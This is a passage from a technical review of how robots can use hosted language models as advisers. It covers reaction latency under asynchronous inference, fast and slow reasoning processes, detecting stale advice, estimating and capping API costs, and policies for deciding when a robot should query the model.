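A robot can move smoothly and still be slow to respond. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FASTER*, work out how long a robot takes to react to an event that happens at a random moment. On average:

stop and wait: 1.5 × latency + 0.5 × time spent executing each chunk

asynchronous: latency + 0.5 × time spent executing each chunk

Running the model asynchronously therefore cuts the average reaction time by only half the latency. Tang and colleagues' fastest hardware had a latency of 23 milliseconds, and their stop-and-wait robot executed each chunk for 500 milliseconds. With those figures, the average reaction time falls from 285 milliseconds to 273.

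Tang and colleagues report a much bigger improvement, with the worst-case reaction time falling from 546 milliseconds to 46. Their asynchronous robot sent a new request as soon as it received each answer, while the stop-and-wait robot finished a half-second chunk before sending another. Nearly all of the gain came from sending requests more often. Under Lu and colleagues' formula, a new request every 40 milliseconds reduces the average reaction time to 43 milliseconds. The provider of a hosted model would charge for each request.

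Lu and colleagues also shorten the wait for the first action. Many models of this type refine every action in the chunk about ten times before releasing any of them. In tests with a drink and a towel, the first ten or so actions came close to their final values after a few passes. FASTER refines the first action in a single pass, sends it to the robot at once, and refines the later ones while the robot is moving. This saves time only on refinement, because the model still has to process the camera image and the request still has to cross the network.

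Smooth motion protects the delivery robot's parcel, but when someone steps out of a doorway, the robot needs to brake at once, however roughly. The local controller must therefore be able to interrupt a chunk of actions at any step.

### How the methods hold up as delay grows

Each of these methods was published with its own tests, so the scores are hard to compare. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) tests four of them on the same simulated tasks. One is A2C2, in which a small extra network runs at every step and adjusts the old action to suit the latest camera image. Another is a version of real-time chunking that the model learns in training, so it needs no extra computation on the robot.

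Most earlier tests had stopped at a delay of 4 steps, or 80 milliseconds at 50 actions a second. Agouzoul estimates that a model running on the robot's own computer would have a delay of 2 steps, and one on a nearby server over a 4G connection 3 steps. For a slow cloud service over 4G the estimate is 13, so the tests went up to 20. These are the approximate success rates on LIBERO, a set of 40 tasks for a simulated arm:

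| Method | No delay | 20 steps of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Switch straight to the new chunk | 61% | 10–12% |
| Real-time chunking | 75% | 20% |
| Real-time chunking, learned in training for delays up to 8 steps | 60% | 25% |
| VLASH, trained for delays up to 16 steps | 57–61% | 56% |
| A2C2 | 70% | 58% |

Real-time chunking performed best with little or no delay, and A2C2 performed best at delays of 4 steps or more. In Kinetix, A2C2 was also the best method at nearly every delay, and it stayed above 90% at 8 steps while straight switching fell below 40%. This is probably because A2C2 is the only one of the four methods that uses a new camera image at every step. However, its corrections raised the computation per chunk by 75% on LIBERO.

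The score in the VLASH row is an upper limit, because Agouzoul's software gave the model the robot's true future positions from recorded data instead of predictions. The test may have been unusually hard for real-time chunking, because the simulated arm executed all 50 actions of every chunk, while the condition from Black and colleagues would allow at most 30 at a delay of 20.

VLASH also depends on the builder knowing the delay before training. In Kinetix, a version trained for delays of up to 15 steps did better than one trained for up to 4 when the delay was 6 steps or more, but scored nearly 10 percentage points lower at short delays.

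### Running a fast process beside a slow one

None of this helps much when answers take seconds, so the robot needs a second process that can act by itself. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* tests this arrangement in Real-Time Reasoning Gym, a set of three games that don't pause for the player. In one the player crosses a busy road, in another it steers a snake towards food that soon disappears, and in the third it cooks with a partner. If no action is ready when the game moves on, the software makes the player keep going in the same direction or, in the cooking game, stand still.

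The tests compared a model that answered within every step, a reasoning model that took as long as it needed, and AgileThinker, which runs both in parallel. AgileThinker's slow process reasons without interruption about a position that may already be out of date. Near the end of each step, its fast process reads the latest position along with whatever reasoning the slow one has produced so far, and picks an action. Scores run from 0 to 1 and average the three games:

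| Change in conditions | Fast model alone | Slow model alone | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| From easy to hard games | 0.89 to 0.15 | – | 0.88 to 0.50 |
| From 32,000 to 4,000 tokens per step | – | 0.92 to 0.05 | 0.90 to 0.58 |

The slow model usually produced no usable action when it was cut off at the deadline, and it scored 0.01, compared with 0.39 for the fast model. AgileThinker depends on reading unfinished reasoning, and the experiments used DeepSeek's models partly because they make that reasoning visible. A builder whose provider hides the reasoning can't use the design in this form.

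In Zheng et al.'s system, RRARA, the robot acts immediately on a simple rule while a language model checks in the background whether the action still makes sense. If it doesn't, the model gives a better target. In HAZARD, the rules alone saved 19% of the value, and adding the background checks raised that to 37% without making the robot wait.

A second version replaced the rules with a list of targets that a language model drew up several moves ahead. The list alone saved 40%, and the list with background checks saved 44%. The large gain that checking gave the crude rules therefore shrank to a small one with this better policy. With only 25 test scenes for each hazard, the 4-point difference could be chance. If a builder can make only a limited number of model calls, a plan that lasts several moves looks like the better use of them.

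The two processes can share one model. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for an 8-billion-parameter model that supervises a search agent. The model took under 0.3 seconds to give a one-word answer, yes or no, on whether the agent needed a correction. It took 30 seconds to work out the correction, in about 1,800 tokens. Reading the prompt took 0.2 seconds in both cases, so almost all of the difference came from generating text. The search agent could safely wait for its correction, but a delivery robot at full speed would travel less than half a metre during the short answer and 45 metres during the long one.

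Acting locally fails when the robot does something before the answer arrives that it can't undo afterwards. If the robot turns back from the fire door while the model is still reading the sign, it will have left by the time the model recommends the lift beside that door. While waiting, the local controller should prefer actions that leave other choices available, such as slowing down, and avoid those that don't, such as entering a lift.

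### Doing the reasoning beforehand

A builder can also use the slow model, or the training it would need, before the robot starts work. In November 2026, Schneider and colleagues published a test of what each part of their training against a running clock contributed in Snake, with the game advancing every 50 tokens:

| Training | Reward on familiar tasks | Reward on a new task |
|---|---|---|
| Game waits for the model | 0.02 | 0.01 |
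| Game keeps running | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| New observations arrive during reasoning | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Game starts slowly and speeds up over the training | 0.85 | 0.60 |

Each row keeps the changes above it. Letting the game run helped by far the most. Feeding in new observations helped more at a slower pace, where it raised the reward on familiar tasks from 0.56 to 0.94. Running two processes in parallel, as AgileThinker does, can't fully make up for a lack of training against the clock. Schneider and colleagues built a version of AgileThinker from a model trained in games that paused while it answered. Averaged over all speeds and both of their games, it earned 18% of the available reward on new tasks, against 83% for the model trained against the clock.

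TORSI, from Pan and colleagues, improves the fast model's instructions without changing its weights. The fast model, Jev, plays ten practice games of each type in real time. Between games, the slow model, GPT-6.1-sol, studies the failures and tries other moves from saved positions with the game paused. It writes short rules, such as keeping an escape route in Snake instead of chasing food into a dead end. Jev tries the draft rules at full speed, and the slow model revises them. Pan and colleagues adopt the new rules only if using them raises the score on a separate set of games.

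After two rounds, Jev's average score on unseen games rose from 13.5 to 24.2 out of 100, with gains in all six types of game and no calls to GPT-6.1-sol during play. The gain depended on the practice, since rules that the slow model wrote just from reading about the failures left the score at 13.1. In the final check, the second round of rules made Jev worse on the validation games in two of the six types, so Pan and colleagues kept the earlier rules for those types.

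Jev is itself a hosted model, so the design removes the slow call but still depends on the network. The same rules also helped StartLux 4B, which Pan and colleagues ran on their own hardware. Its average score rose from 12.2 to 25.1, mostly because its score in the obstacle-running game rose from 2.0 to 64.5. The larger StartLux 27B improved overall but got worse at two games.

The delivery robot's builder can't return a real corridor to a saved position, so the practice stage would need a simulator of the building. Prepared rules also cover only the kinds of trouble that came up in practice. The robot could use them to deal with a blocked door, but it would still need a model to read a new handwritten sign.

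### Recognising stale advice

The software can catch most stale advice if it records, with each question, the time of the observation, an expiry time, and the facts the answer will depend on.

As with the action age, the timestamp should record when the camera took the image, not when the software sent the request. The robot should calculate the age using only its own clock, so that a difference between its clock and the provider's can't distort the result.

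The deadline for each decision gives the latest sensible expiry time. For the delivery robot, the records might look like this:

| Advice | Expires after | Facts to recheck before acting |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the trolley on the left | 6 seconds | The trolley hasn't moved, the left side is clear, and the robot can still change course |
| Take lift B | 20 seconds | Lift B is working and the robot hasn't passed it |
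| Turn back and use the other corridor | 1 minute | The door is still blocked and the robot is still in front of it |

The robot has to recheck the facts even when the answer is recent, because a trolley can move in two seconds. Pan and colleagues do this in their version of Tetris, where the piece keeps falling while the model chooses a place for it. When the answer arrives, the software checks whether the piece can still reach that place. If it can't, the software can query the model again.

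Zheng et al. combine age and change in one staleness score. Their software saves a snapshot of the scene when it makes a plan, and later compares it with the current scene:

staleness = weighted sum of (time passed, robot's movement, changes to objects, changes to the hazard)

It discards the plan once the score reaches a threshold. Suppose the delivery robot's builder gives time a weight of 0.2, movement 0.3 and objects 0.5, leaves out the hazard, and sets the threshold at 0.5. Each part runs from 0 to 1, and time reaches 1 after a minute. If the trolley was the only object in the snapshot and someone has since wheeled it away, an answer only 8 seconds old scores 0.53, and the robot discards it. If nothing has moved, an answer 50 seconds old scores 0.17, and the robot keeps it.

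A single score can understate a critical change. Its object part measures the share of objects that have changed, weighted by importance, so in a scene with ten equally important objects, a lift going out of service would add only 0.05. It is safer to give each fact the advice depends on its own pass-or-fail test, and to use the score for gradual change. Passing these tests only shows that the advice is current, so the recommended action still needs its own safety check.

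Some of an expired answer may be worth keeping. The slow process in AgileThinker nearly always lags behind the game, but its reasoning still helps because much of it concerns goals that last for many steps. Similarly, "the sign says this lift is out of order" stays useful until somebody takes the sign down, whereas "turn left now" is useless after a few seconds. If the builder asks the model to return facts separately from the recommendation, each can have its own expiry time, and the robot doesn't have to ask the model to read the same sign twice.

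## Estimating what the advice will cost

The provider of a hosted model charges for the tokens in each question and each answer, so a builder can estimate the bill before the robot makes a single call:

cost per hour = calls per hour × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

Providers quote prices per million tokens, and an output token often costs five times as much as an input token. Take round prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The delivery robot's 3,000 input tokens then cost 0.9 cents and its 200 output tokens cost 0.3 cents, which makes 1.2 cents a call. Over an eight-hour day, the bill depends on how often the robot asks:

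| How often the robot asks | Calls a day | Cost a day |
|---|---|---|
| At every control step | 576,000 | $6,912 |
| Every second | 28,800 | $346 |
| Every minute | 480 | $5.76 |
| 40 times a day | 40 | $0.48 |

The first row is mostly theoretical, since the model can't answer that fast. At 40 calls a day per robot, the advice costs about $175 a year for one robot and about $7,000 for forty.

### List prices in late 2026

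Current prices range from well below these round figures to well above them. The table shows what the same call would cost at the standard prices in Anthropic's *Pricing*, OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Google's price list.

| Model | Input, per million | Output, per million | One call | 40 calls | A call every second for a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 | 3.2 cents | $1.28 | $922 |
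| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | 1.6 cents | $0.64 | $461 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 | 0.8 cents | $0.32 | $230 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (until 31 December) | $0.75 | $3.75 | 0.3 cents | $0.12 | $86 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.50 | 0.04 cents | $0.016 | $11.52 |

Calling a small model every second costs $11.52 a day, so cost alone no longer rules it out. Delay or bad advice, like the advice that held back Shihab and colleagues' learner, still might.

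List prices also go out of date. Google will double the price of Gemini 3.8 Flash on 1 January 2027. Comparing per-token prices between generations can mislead, because newer models may split the same text into more tokens. eesel AI's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, cites a figure from Anthropic of roughly 30% more tokens for Claude 4.7 and later. Sonnet 5.5 is a third cheaper per token than the older Sonnet models that Anthropic still lists at $3 and $15, but with 30% more tokens the saving on the same text is about 13%.

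### Why bills exceed the estimate

Many models generate reasoning before they answer, and the customer pays for it even when it is hidden. Google's output prices, for example, include what it calls "thinking tokens". Some answers also arrive too late or in a form the robot's software can't read, so the robot has to ask again. A better estimate includes both:

cost per usable answer = (input tokens × input price + (answer tokens + reasoning tokens) × output price) ÷ share of answers the robot can use

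At the round prices, 2,000 tokens of reasoning add 3 cents, raising the cost of a call from 1.2 cents to 4.2. If the robot can use only nine answers in ten, the average cost per usable answer is 4.7 cents, nearly four times the first estimate.

That assumes the robot stops calling the model once it has an answer. If a fault makes the robot reject every answer and immediately call again, it makes 2,400 calls in an hour. At 1.2 cents each, they cost $28.80, as much as 60 normal days.

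Overspending can also build up more slowly, as the prompt grows. If each call adds 1,000 tokens to a record of earlier exchanges and the robot sends the whole record every time, the prompt grows from 3,000 tokens to 42,000 by the 40th call. The day then costs $2.82 instead of 48 cents. If nobody clears the record overnight, the second day costs $7.62. Some models also cost more per token when the prompt is long. On Claude Haiku 5.5, every token in a request costs five times as much once the prompt passes 100,000 tokens.

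Costs multiply when agents call each other. If a planning agent consults five others and each of those consults five more, one question takes 31 calls and costs 37 cents. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model can coordinate more than a thousand subagents, model instances working on parts of a larger task.

Software that tracks spending can miss some of these tokens. With Anthropic's adviser tool, the main totals in the usage record leave out tokens from the adviser, which is the stronger model. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, the main total is 531 output tokens, but the adviser generated another 1,612, billed at a higher price. The main output limit doesn't apply to the adviser either, so the builder has to set a separate one.

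The cost of an unusual day is harder to predict. If a lift fails and all forty robots ask for help once a minute for eight hours, the day costs $230 instead of $19.20. The builder should estimate the cost of the worst plausible day as well as the average one.

### Making each call cheaper

Cutting the robot's answer from 200 tokens to 20 saves time and lowers the cost from 1.2 cents to 0.93. Paying for faster service is worse value here. Anthropic's fast mode, available on some models, doubles the price for up to 2.5 times the output speed. At the maximum speed, the full answer would take 0.9 seconds, still longer than the short one, and cost 2.4 cents. OpenAI's Ultrafast service costs three times the standard rate on its newest models, and will cost six times the standard rate from March 2027.

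Prompt caching lowers the price of text that the robot sends repeatedly. The provider stores the processed beginning of a prompt and reuses it when another prompt starts with exactly the same text. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store text for five minutes, or twice the input price to store it for an hour. Reusing the stored text costs a tenth of the input price on most models and less on the newest.

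For one delivery robot, five-minute caching would probably raise the bill. Its 40 calls come about 12 minutes apart, so each stored copy usually expires unused. If 2,500 of its 3,000 input tokens are a fixed map and instructions, a call would cost 1.39 cents instead of 1.2. But forty robots that share the same map and instructions together make a call every 18 seconds, so most calls reuse the stored copy and cost a little over half a cent each.

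Martin (2026) warns in *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* that a changing value near the start of the prompt, such as a timestamp, breaks the cache, so the robot should put the time of its observation at the end, after the map. In one Anthropic test, on simulated customer service for a shop, about 93% of the prompt could be cached, and caching cut spending by about 73% with no change in the pass rate.

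Smaller models can save more money, but the builder has to test them on the robot's own questions. Martin describes an automated search that moved a customer-support system from Claude Opus 4.8 to the cheaper Sonnet 5, set to do less reasoning. Accuracy on the practice tickets first fell from 98.9%, with the stronger model the search had tried just before, to 88.9%, but changes to the prompt brought it back up. On 14 tickets kept out of the search, the final version scored 90.5% and the original system 78.6%, and the final version cost about a fifth as much. Fourteen tickets are too few to show that the cheaper system was more accurate, but the saving is large enough to take seriously.

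Another approach is to send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one. LiteLLM, which makes software for this, reports saving 40% while keeping 97% of the quality of Claude Opus 5 on 220 prompts. On 8,399 prompts, it saved 75% but kept only 87% of the quality.

Whether a loss of quality is acceptable depends on what a bad answer costs. Lecture slides from UT Austin recommend dividing the total cost, including human review and rework, by the number of results that pass a quality check. Suppose a bad recommendation leaves the delivery robot stuck and an employee spends five minutes freeing it. At $30 an hour, the rescue costs $2.50, as much as 208 calls. A cheaper model that causes one extra rescue a day would cost more than it could save on 40 calls.

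A local model has no charge per token, but it needs a computer, and an $11,000 workstation that lasts three years costs about $10 a day before electricity and maintenance. That is less than the $19.20 a day that advice for forty robots would cost at the round prices, but more than the 64 cents it would cost with Claude Haiku 5.5. At this level of use, the stronger reason to run a model locally is that it doesn't need the internet.

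### How paying for advice can lower the total

Advice can also pay for itself when it saves other paid work. When Anthropic launched the adviser tool in April 2026, it reported a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the work and could consult the more expensive Opus 4.6. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of software problems in nine programming languages, the pair scored 2.7 percentage points higher than Sonnet alone and cost 11.9% less per task.

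The saving is possible because an agent sends its growing record to the model at every step, so avoiding a step saves thousands of tokens. Suppose a task takes 30 steps. The prompt starts at 3,000 tokens and grows by 1,000 a step, and each step produces 300 output tokens. At $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the task costs $1.71.

Suppose two consultations cut the task to 24 steps, and those steps cost $1.15. If the adviser reads 31,000 tokens and generates 3,200 in total, at $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million generated, it adds 24 cents. The new total is $1.39, about a fifth less than without the advice. If the advice had saved only two steps, the total would have risen slightly, to $1.75. Caching makes each step cheaper, so avoiding steps saves less.

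In Anthropic's comparison on SWE-bench Multilingual, however, Sonnet ran with reasoning on when it worked alone and off when it had an adviser. Part of the 11.9% may therefore come from switching off reasoning. To separate this from the adviser's effect, Anthropic would also have had to test Sonnet alone without reasoning.

BrowseComp tests whether a model can find hard-to-locate information on the web. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, answered 19.7% of 1,266 questions correctly by itself and 41.2% with Opus as its adviser, with reasoning off in every run. The pair cost more than Haiku alone, but the improvement may be worth the extra money. The pair also cost 85% less per task than Sonnet alone, though its score was 29% lower.

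All these results come from Anthropic, which sells both models, so a builder should repeat the comparison on real tasks. Anthropic currently says that adding an Opus adviser keeps the total cost similar or lower for a Sonnet user but raises it for a Haiku user. The benefit shrinks as the cheaper model's ability approaches the adviser's.

Anthropic also found that limiting the adviser to 2,048 tokens per consultation cut its average output about sevenfold on a hard reasoning test, with no detectable loss of quality. The test used only 40 problems per setting, so it could easily have missed a small loss.

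The delivery robot's local controller doesn't use paid tokens for its steps, so advice can save money only by preventing a wasted trip or a rescue.

### What it costs to let the model run the loop

How much control the builder gives the model also affects the cost. Kara, Mate and colleagues compared two designs in *Large Language Models for Self-Adaptive Systems*. In one, ordinary software monitored the system and carried out changes, while a language model judged whether a change was needed and planned it. In the other, the model ran the whole loop and chose when to look up the system's status, check its history or act.

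They tested both designs on two simulated networks. In a network of wireless sensors, the system had to save energy without losing too many messages. In a computer network infected with malware, it had to cut connections to stop the spread while keeping the network usable. The models had 8 to 12 billion parameters and ran on a local workstation. Software checks rejected any action that broke the network's rules.

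| | Hand-written rules | Model inside the loop | Model running the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per step | About 2 ms | 1–9 s | 11–45 s |
| Median tokens per step | None | Roughly 1,000–10,000 | Up to about 14,000 |
| Rejected actions, sensor network (Qwen3.5-9B) | 0% | 5.6% | 10.6% |
| Rejected actions, malware network (Qwen3.5-9B) | 0% | 43.5% | 90.0% |

Running the loop took up to about twice as many tokens. It also made the cost less predictable, because the model could make one or two lookups in a step, or many more. At $3 per million input tokens, 14,000 tokens would cost at least 4.2 cents, and more if some were output. A builder using this design should budget from the most expensive steps as well as the median.

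The checks rejected Qwen's actions more often when Qwen ran the loop, but on the sensor network they rejected Ministral's slightly less often when Ministral ran it. Kara and colleagues found that the choice of model affected the rejection rate more than the choice of design did.

Giving the model more control brought some gains. With Qwen running the loop, the sensor network lost 6.5% of its messages, compared with 11.4% under the hand-written rules, but used about 12% more energy. In the malware test, the model kept about 90% of the computers healthy, compared with 81% under the rules, but left fewer connections in place. Larger models might break fewer rules, but these results give a builder who already has good rules little reason to pay for a model at every step.

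### Spending caps

A spending cap limits how much a retry loop can cost, but it can also cut off advice when the robots most need it. OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes an alert, which sends a notification and lets calls continue, and a hard limit, which makes calls fail until someone raises the limit or a new month begins. OpenAI warns that a hard limit "can interrupt production traffic".

Suppose questions from the forty robots normally cost $576 in a 30-day month and the builder sets a hard limit of $600. The lift fails on the 25th, when the robots have already used $461. Each robot then asks one question a minute, which uses up the remaining $139 in just under five hours, while the lift is still out of order, and leaves the robots without an adviser for the rest of the month.

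A price rise can also push spending to the cap on ordinary days. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, advice for the forty robots would cost $149 in December, below a monthly cap of $200. At January's prices, spending would reach the cap on the 21st.

Other people's spending can also cut the robots off from the model. According to Google's *Billing*, when a prepaid balance reaches zero, calls from every project on that billing account stop at the same time. An unrelated experiment in the same company could use up the shared balance, so it is safer to give the robots their own billing account.

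Spending caps can also let calls continue past the limit or block them before it is reached. Google's billing data can lag by about ten minutes, during which forty robots stuck in retry loops could spend $192. In a forum post, *Project limits not being respected*, an OpenAI customer reported that calls continued after a project had passed its $1 budget. In *429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED “monthly spending cap exceeded” despite cap set to ¥20,000* (2026), a Google customer reported that calls failed at less than half the cap. Nobody has verified either report. Torii notes that OpenAI removed its hard caps earlier in 2026 and brought them back on 22 July, so a builder can't assume that a provider's controls will stay the same.

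The robot's own software should therefore do most of the budgeting. It can count tokens as it uses them, alert a person early, and refuse routine questions first to save money for urgent ones. The provider's hard limit can then be set well above the cost of the worst plausible day, as a last resort. The software also has to recognise the error codes for a spent budget, since OpenAI explains that retrying won't restore access.

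An hourly call limit on each robot catches a fault sooner than a monthly cap on the whole fleet. With a limit of 60 calls an hour, every robot could still call the model once a minute during the lift failure, but a robot stuck in a retry loop for an hour would cost 72 cents instead of $28.80.

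## Deciding when to ask

Even with a budget of 40 calls a day, the delivery robot's builder has to decide which 40 moments to spend them on. In principle the robot should ask whenever the expected improvement in its action is worth more than the call and the wait together:

ask if expected improvement > price of the call + cost of waiting

Advice can only improve an action by changing it, and some changes are for the worse:

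expected improvement = chance of a change × (chance it is right × saving − chance it is wrong × loss)

Suppose advice changes what the robot does in 20% of calls. A right change saves 50 cents, and a wrong one loses $2, mostly because an employee has to go and free the robot. If 80% of the changes are right, the call is worth nothing even before its price:

0.2 × (0.8 × $0.50 − 0.2 × $2.00) = $0.00

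If 90% are right, it is worth 5 cents:

0.2 × (0.9 × $0.50 − 0.1 × $2.00) = $0.05

The call costs 1.2 cents at the round prices used earlier. If an hour of the robot's time is worth $6, a typical wait of 1.5 seconds adds 0.25 cents and a slow one of 8 seconds adds 1.3 cents. At 90%, the robot gains about 3.5 cents from a typical call. It breaks even at about 83%.

These percentages count only the answers that change the robot's action, and a model's overall accuracy can be much higher. Suppose the model changes the action in 20% of calls and correctly confirms the robot's own choice in the other 80%. If 80% of its changes are right, 96% of all its answers are right, but the robot still gains nothing by asking. A builder who had measured only overall accuracy would probably have the robot ask anyway.

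The size of the loss also matters. Ignoring the price of the call, changes break even when the share of right changes equals loss ÷ (loss + saving). That share is 80% here, because a wrong change costs four times what a right one saves. If 80% of changes are right, a check that stopped half of the wrong ones and none of the right ones would raise the value of a call, before its price, from nothing to 4 cents.

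The hard part is that the robot has to estimate all of this before it sees the answer.

### Why being unsure isn't enough

Many asking policies skip the estimate and have the robot ask when the local controller's uncertainty is high. Uncertainty is not part of the rule, so it is useful only to the extent that it predicts whether advice will improve the action.

Suppose the delivery robot is very unsure whether an object in the corridor is a mop bucket or a plant pot. It will steer round the object either way, so asking the language model wouldn't change what it does. Now suppose it is heading for a lift it has used a thousand times and passes a new paper sign that its software doesn't recognise as important. It isn't unsure at all, but asking would save it a wasted trip. Shihab and colleagues make the same point in general terms. An unfamiliar situation needs no advice if every plausible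 estimate favours the same action, while a small correction in a familiar situation can change which action is best.

The value of asking the language model also depends on how good its advice is, which the robot's uncertainty does not measure. If the model is just as uncertain as the robot, asking it only adds a delay.

### Schedules and uncertainty thresholds

The simplest asking policy is a fixed schedule, such as every hundredth step, or once at the start of a task and once before the end. It doesn't estimate when advice would help, so it will often call the model when advice is of no use. It is still worth testing, because a more complex policy must outperform it to justify the extra work.

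A threshold policy asks the language model for advice when a measure of uncertainty rises above a set level. In *When to ASK*, Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026) tested one in FrozenLake, a simulated grid where the player has to reach a goal without falling into a hole. At every step, their software runs the trained policy 100 times on the same observation, each time switching off a random fifth of the network. The total uncertainty is high if the results differ between runs, or if each run spreads its probability over several actions. When it exceeds the threshold, a language model is shown the action the trained policy would have taken and then picks the action to take.

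On new maps of a familiar size, asking a language model for advice didn't help. The policy alone averaged a reward of 0.93 on 6×6 maps, and no adviser improved on that. On 8×8 maps the policy alone averaged 0.79, and adding an adviser with 3 billion parameters lowered the average to 0.71. In transfer tasks, which differed more from the policy's training, the policy and adviser together reached 0.95.

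The best threshold depended heavily on the adviser. Monteiro and colleagues searched for it automatically and found that models with 3 to 14 billion parameters needed a threshold above 0.9, which suppressed most of their bad suggestions. With a 72-billion-parameter model on 7×7 maps, the best threshold was 0.12. At that setting, the policy queried the model at nearly every step and still averaged 0.89. So a builder who changes the adviser has to set the threshold again, even if the robot stays the same.

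A simpler way to choose a threshold is to set it just above the policy's average uncertainty. *When in Doubt, Plan It Out* (2026) measured this average for a trained policy on a separate set of maps, got about 0.09, and set the threshold at 0.1. This identifies moments when the policy is more uncertain than usual, but it doesn't control how many calls the system will make.

In *ReDAct*, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) start instead from the number of calls they can afford. Their agent uses a cheap language model by default and hands a decision to a stronger one when the cheap model's uncertainty exceeds a threshold. They record that uncertainty over 100 practice tasks, then pick the threshold that would have produced the number of handovers they want. The delivery robot's builder could do the same. If the robot reaches 1,000 decision points a day and the builder can afford 40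 calls, the threshold should be set so that the robot asks on the most uncertain 4% of decisions.

The uncertainty score is calculated from the probabilities the cheap model assigns to its output tokens, which are not available for every hosted model. The score was only moderately informative. Piatrashyn and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label 2,411 steps as sensible or mistaken. When a mistaken step was compared with a sensible one, both picked at random, the mistaken step had the higher uncertainty about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Scores taken from the model's written reasoning were less informative than those taken from its choice of action.

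The agent handed over about 15% of its decisions. In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, one cheap model succeeded 68.3% of the time alone and 80.8% with GPT-5.2 taking over when it was unsure. GPT-5.2 alone scored 78.3%. When the agent instead handed over decisions at random, at a rate chosen to give the same number on average, it scored 77.0%. In MiniGrid, a family of simulated grid worlds, the scores were 85.5% alone, 95.0% with the best thresholds and 93.0% with random handovers. In both tests, most of the benefit came from having a stronger model make some of the decisions. Choosing when to hand over added only 2 to 4 points, which could be chance.

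Some agents use the same design to decide whether to use an outside tool. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes one that answers directly if its confidence exceeds a threshold set on a small sample, and otherwise looks for more information. Skipping the search also avoids exposing the model to misleading outside information when it could already answer correctly.

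### Learning the moment by trial and error

When2Ask, the method behind the robot in Hu and colleagues' work that keeps to its plan until a learned rule calls for a new one, treats asking as an action like any other. A small network looks at the latest observation and the current plan and chooses between carrying on and asking the language model. It learns by reinforcement learning, with the reward for the task as its guide and one addition:

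reward = task reward − penalty, if the robot asked and the plan stayed the same

If the robot asks ten times and the plan changes three times, it is penalized seven times. Over many attempts it learns to ask when something has happened that will change the plan, such as finding the key it was looking for. Hu and colleagues tested this in MiniGrid and in Habitat, a simulator of household robots, and the robot solved each task with only a few calls to the language model.

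The penalty directly addresses the mop bucket problem, because it applies to every question whose answer doesn't change the robot's plan. But a wrong answer that does change the plan incurs no penalty, so the network learns to avoid such advice only if the task then goes badly often enough. Training also takes many practice runs, which a builder usually can't do without a simulator.

*WhatWhen2Ask* (Thirumalai, 2025), an MIT thesis, combines a confidence trigger with a choice of advisers. When the robot has low confidence in its action and advice seems likely to help, it consults BLIP-2, a free model that can describe images, before GPT-4o, which costs money for each call. It filters the hints and feeds the accepted ones into its decision network. In HomeGrid, a simulated house, the success rate rose from 38% to 54%, and the robot made queries in fewer than 6% of steps. Thirumalai found that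 the confidence trigger, the filter and the order of the models each contributed.

Asking the cheaper model first almost always saves money. At the December prices given earlier, a call to Claude Haiku 5.5 costs an eightieth as much as one to Claude Fable 5.2, so Haiku only has to settle more than 1 question in 80. But each question it can't settle takes two calls, which for the delivery robot means about 3 seconds instead of 1.5. The greater danger is that the cheaper model settles a question wrongly, because that question never reaches the stronger model.

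### Predicting what an answer would be worth

The method that follows the rule most closely is the value-of-advice gating of Shihab and colleagues, published in September 2026. Before each possible call, their software goes through these steps:

1. It predicts the answers the model might give, with a probability for each, including an answer it can't read. It learns these probabilities from the answers it has already paid for.
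2. For each answer, it works out what it would actually do. If it would reject the suggested action, the result is the action it would have taken anyway.
3. It estimates how well things would go after each of those decisions and takes the average, weighted by the probabilities.
4. It subtracts the value of acting without advice, and then a margin for errors in its own estimates.
5. It makes the call if what is left is at least the price.

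Suppose the delivery robot is at the blocked fire door and plans to wait. It assigns a probability of 70% to the reply "wait", 20% to "take lift B", and 10% to an unreadable reply. Only the second reply would change its plan, and the robot estimates taking lift B would save 15 cents. The expected gain from asking is therefore 3 cents. Subtracting a margin of 1 cent leaves 2 cents, so the robot should make a call that costs 1.2 cents but not one that costs 3.2.

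Shihab and colleagues tested this on two BabyAI tasks, GoToObj and GoToLocal. In GoToObj, the learner has to reach an object in an otherwise empty room. GoToLocal adds other objects to confuse it. Each figure below covers 60 episodes, averaged over 20 repeats, with the smaller of the two advisers. The larger one gave nearly the same results.

| Asking policy | GoToObj: reward per episode | GoToObj: calls | GoToLocal: reward per episode | GoToLocal: calls |
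|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.093 | 0 | 0.124 | 0 |
| At every step | 0.056 | 3,408 | 0.054 | 3,413 |
| When uncertain | 0.087 | 557 | 0.111 | 585 |
| When the predicted value covers the price | 0.122 | 75 | 0.116 | 59 |

On GoToObj, the gating raised the reward by about 0.03 over never asking, with either adviser, and made over 97% fewer calls than asking at every step. On GoToLocal it made no detectable difference. On both tasks, asking when uncertain was no better than never asking.

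The natural conclusion is that the gating found the right moments on GoToObj. To check this, Shihab and colleagues ran two more policies with the same number of calls, one that placed them at random and one that used them up early:

| Task and size of adviser | Gating | Same number at random | Same number early |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoToObj, 1.5 billion | 0.116 | 0.097 | 0.106 |
| GoToObj, 7 billion | 0.108 | 0.106 | 0.100 |
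| GoToLocal, 1.5 billion | 0.103 | 0.118 | 0.102 |
| GoToLocal, 7 billion | 0.102 | 0.114 | 0.105 |

Gating beat random timing in only the first of the four rows, and it never clearly beat making the calls early. On GoToObj, it helped mainly by keeping the number of calls small, when asking at every step would have done harm. In a longer run of 500 episodes, its advantage over never asking had shrunk to 0.016 by the end, too small to distinguish from zero, and the early schedule did about as well as gating throughout.

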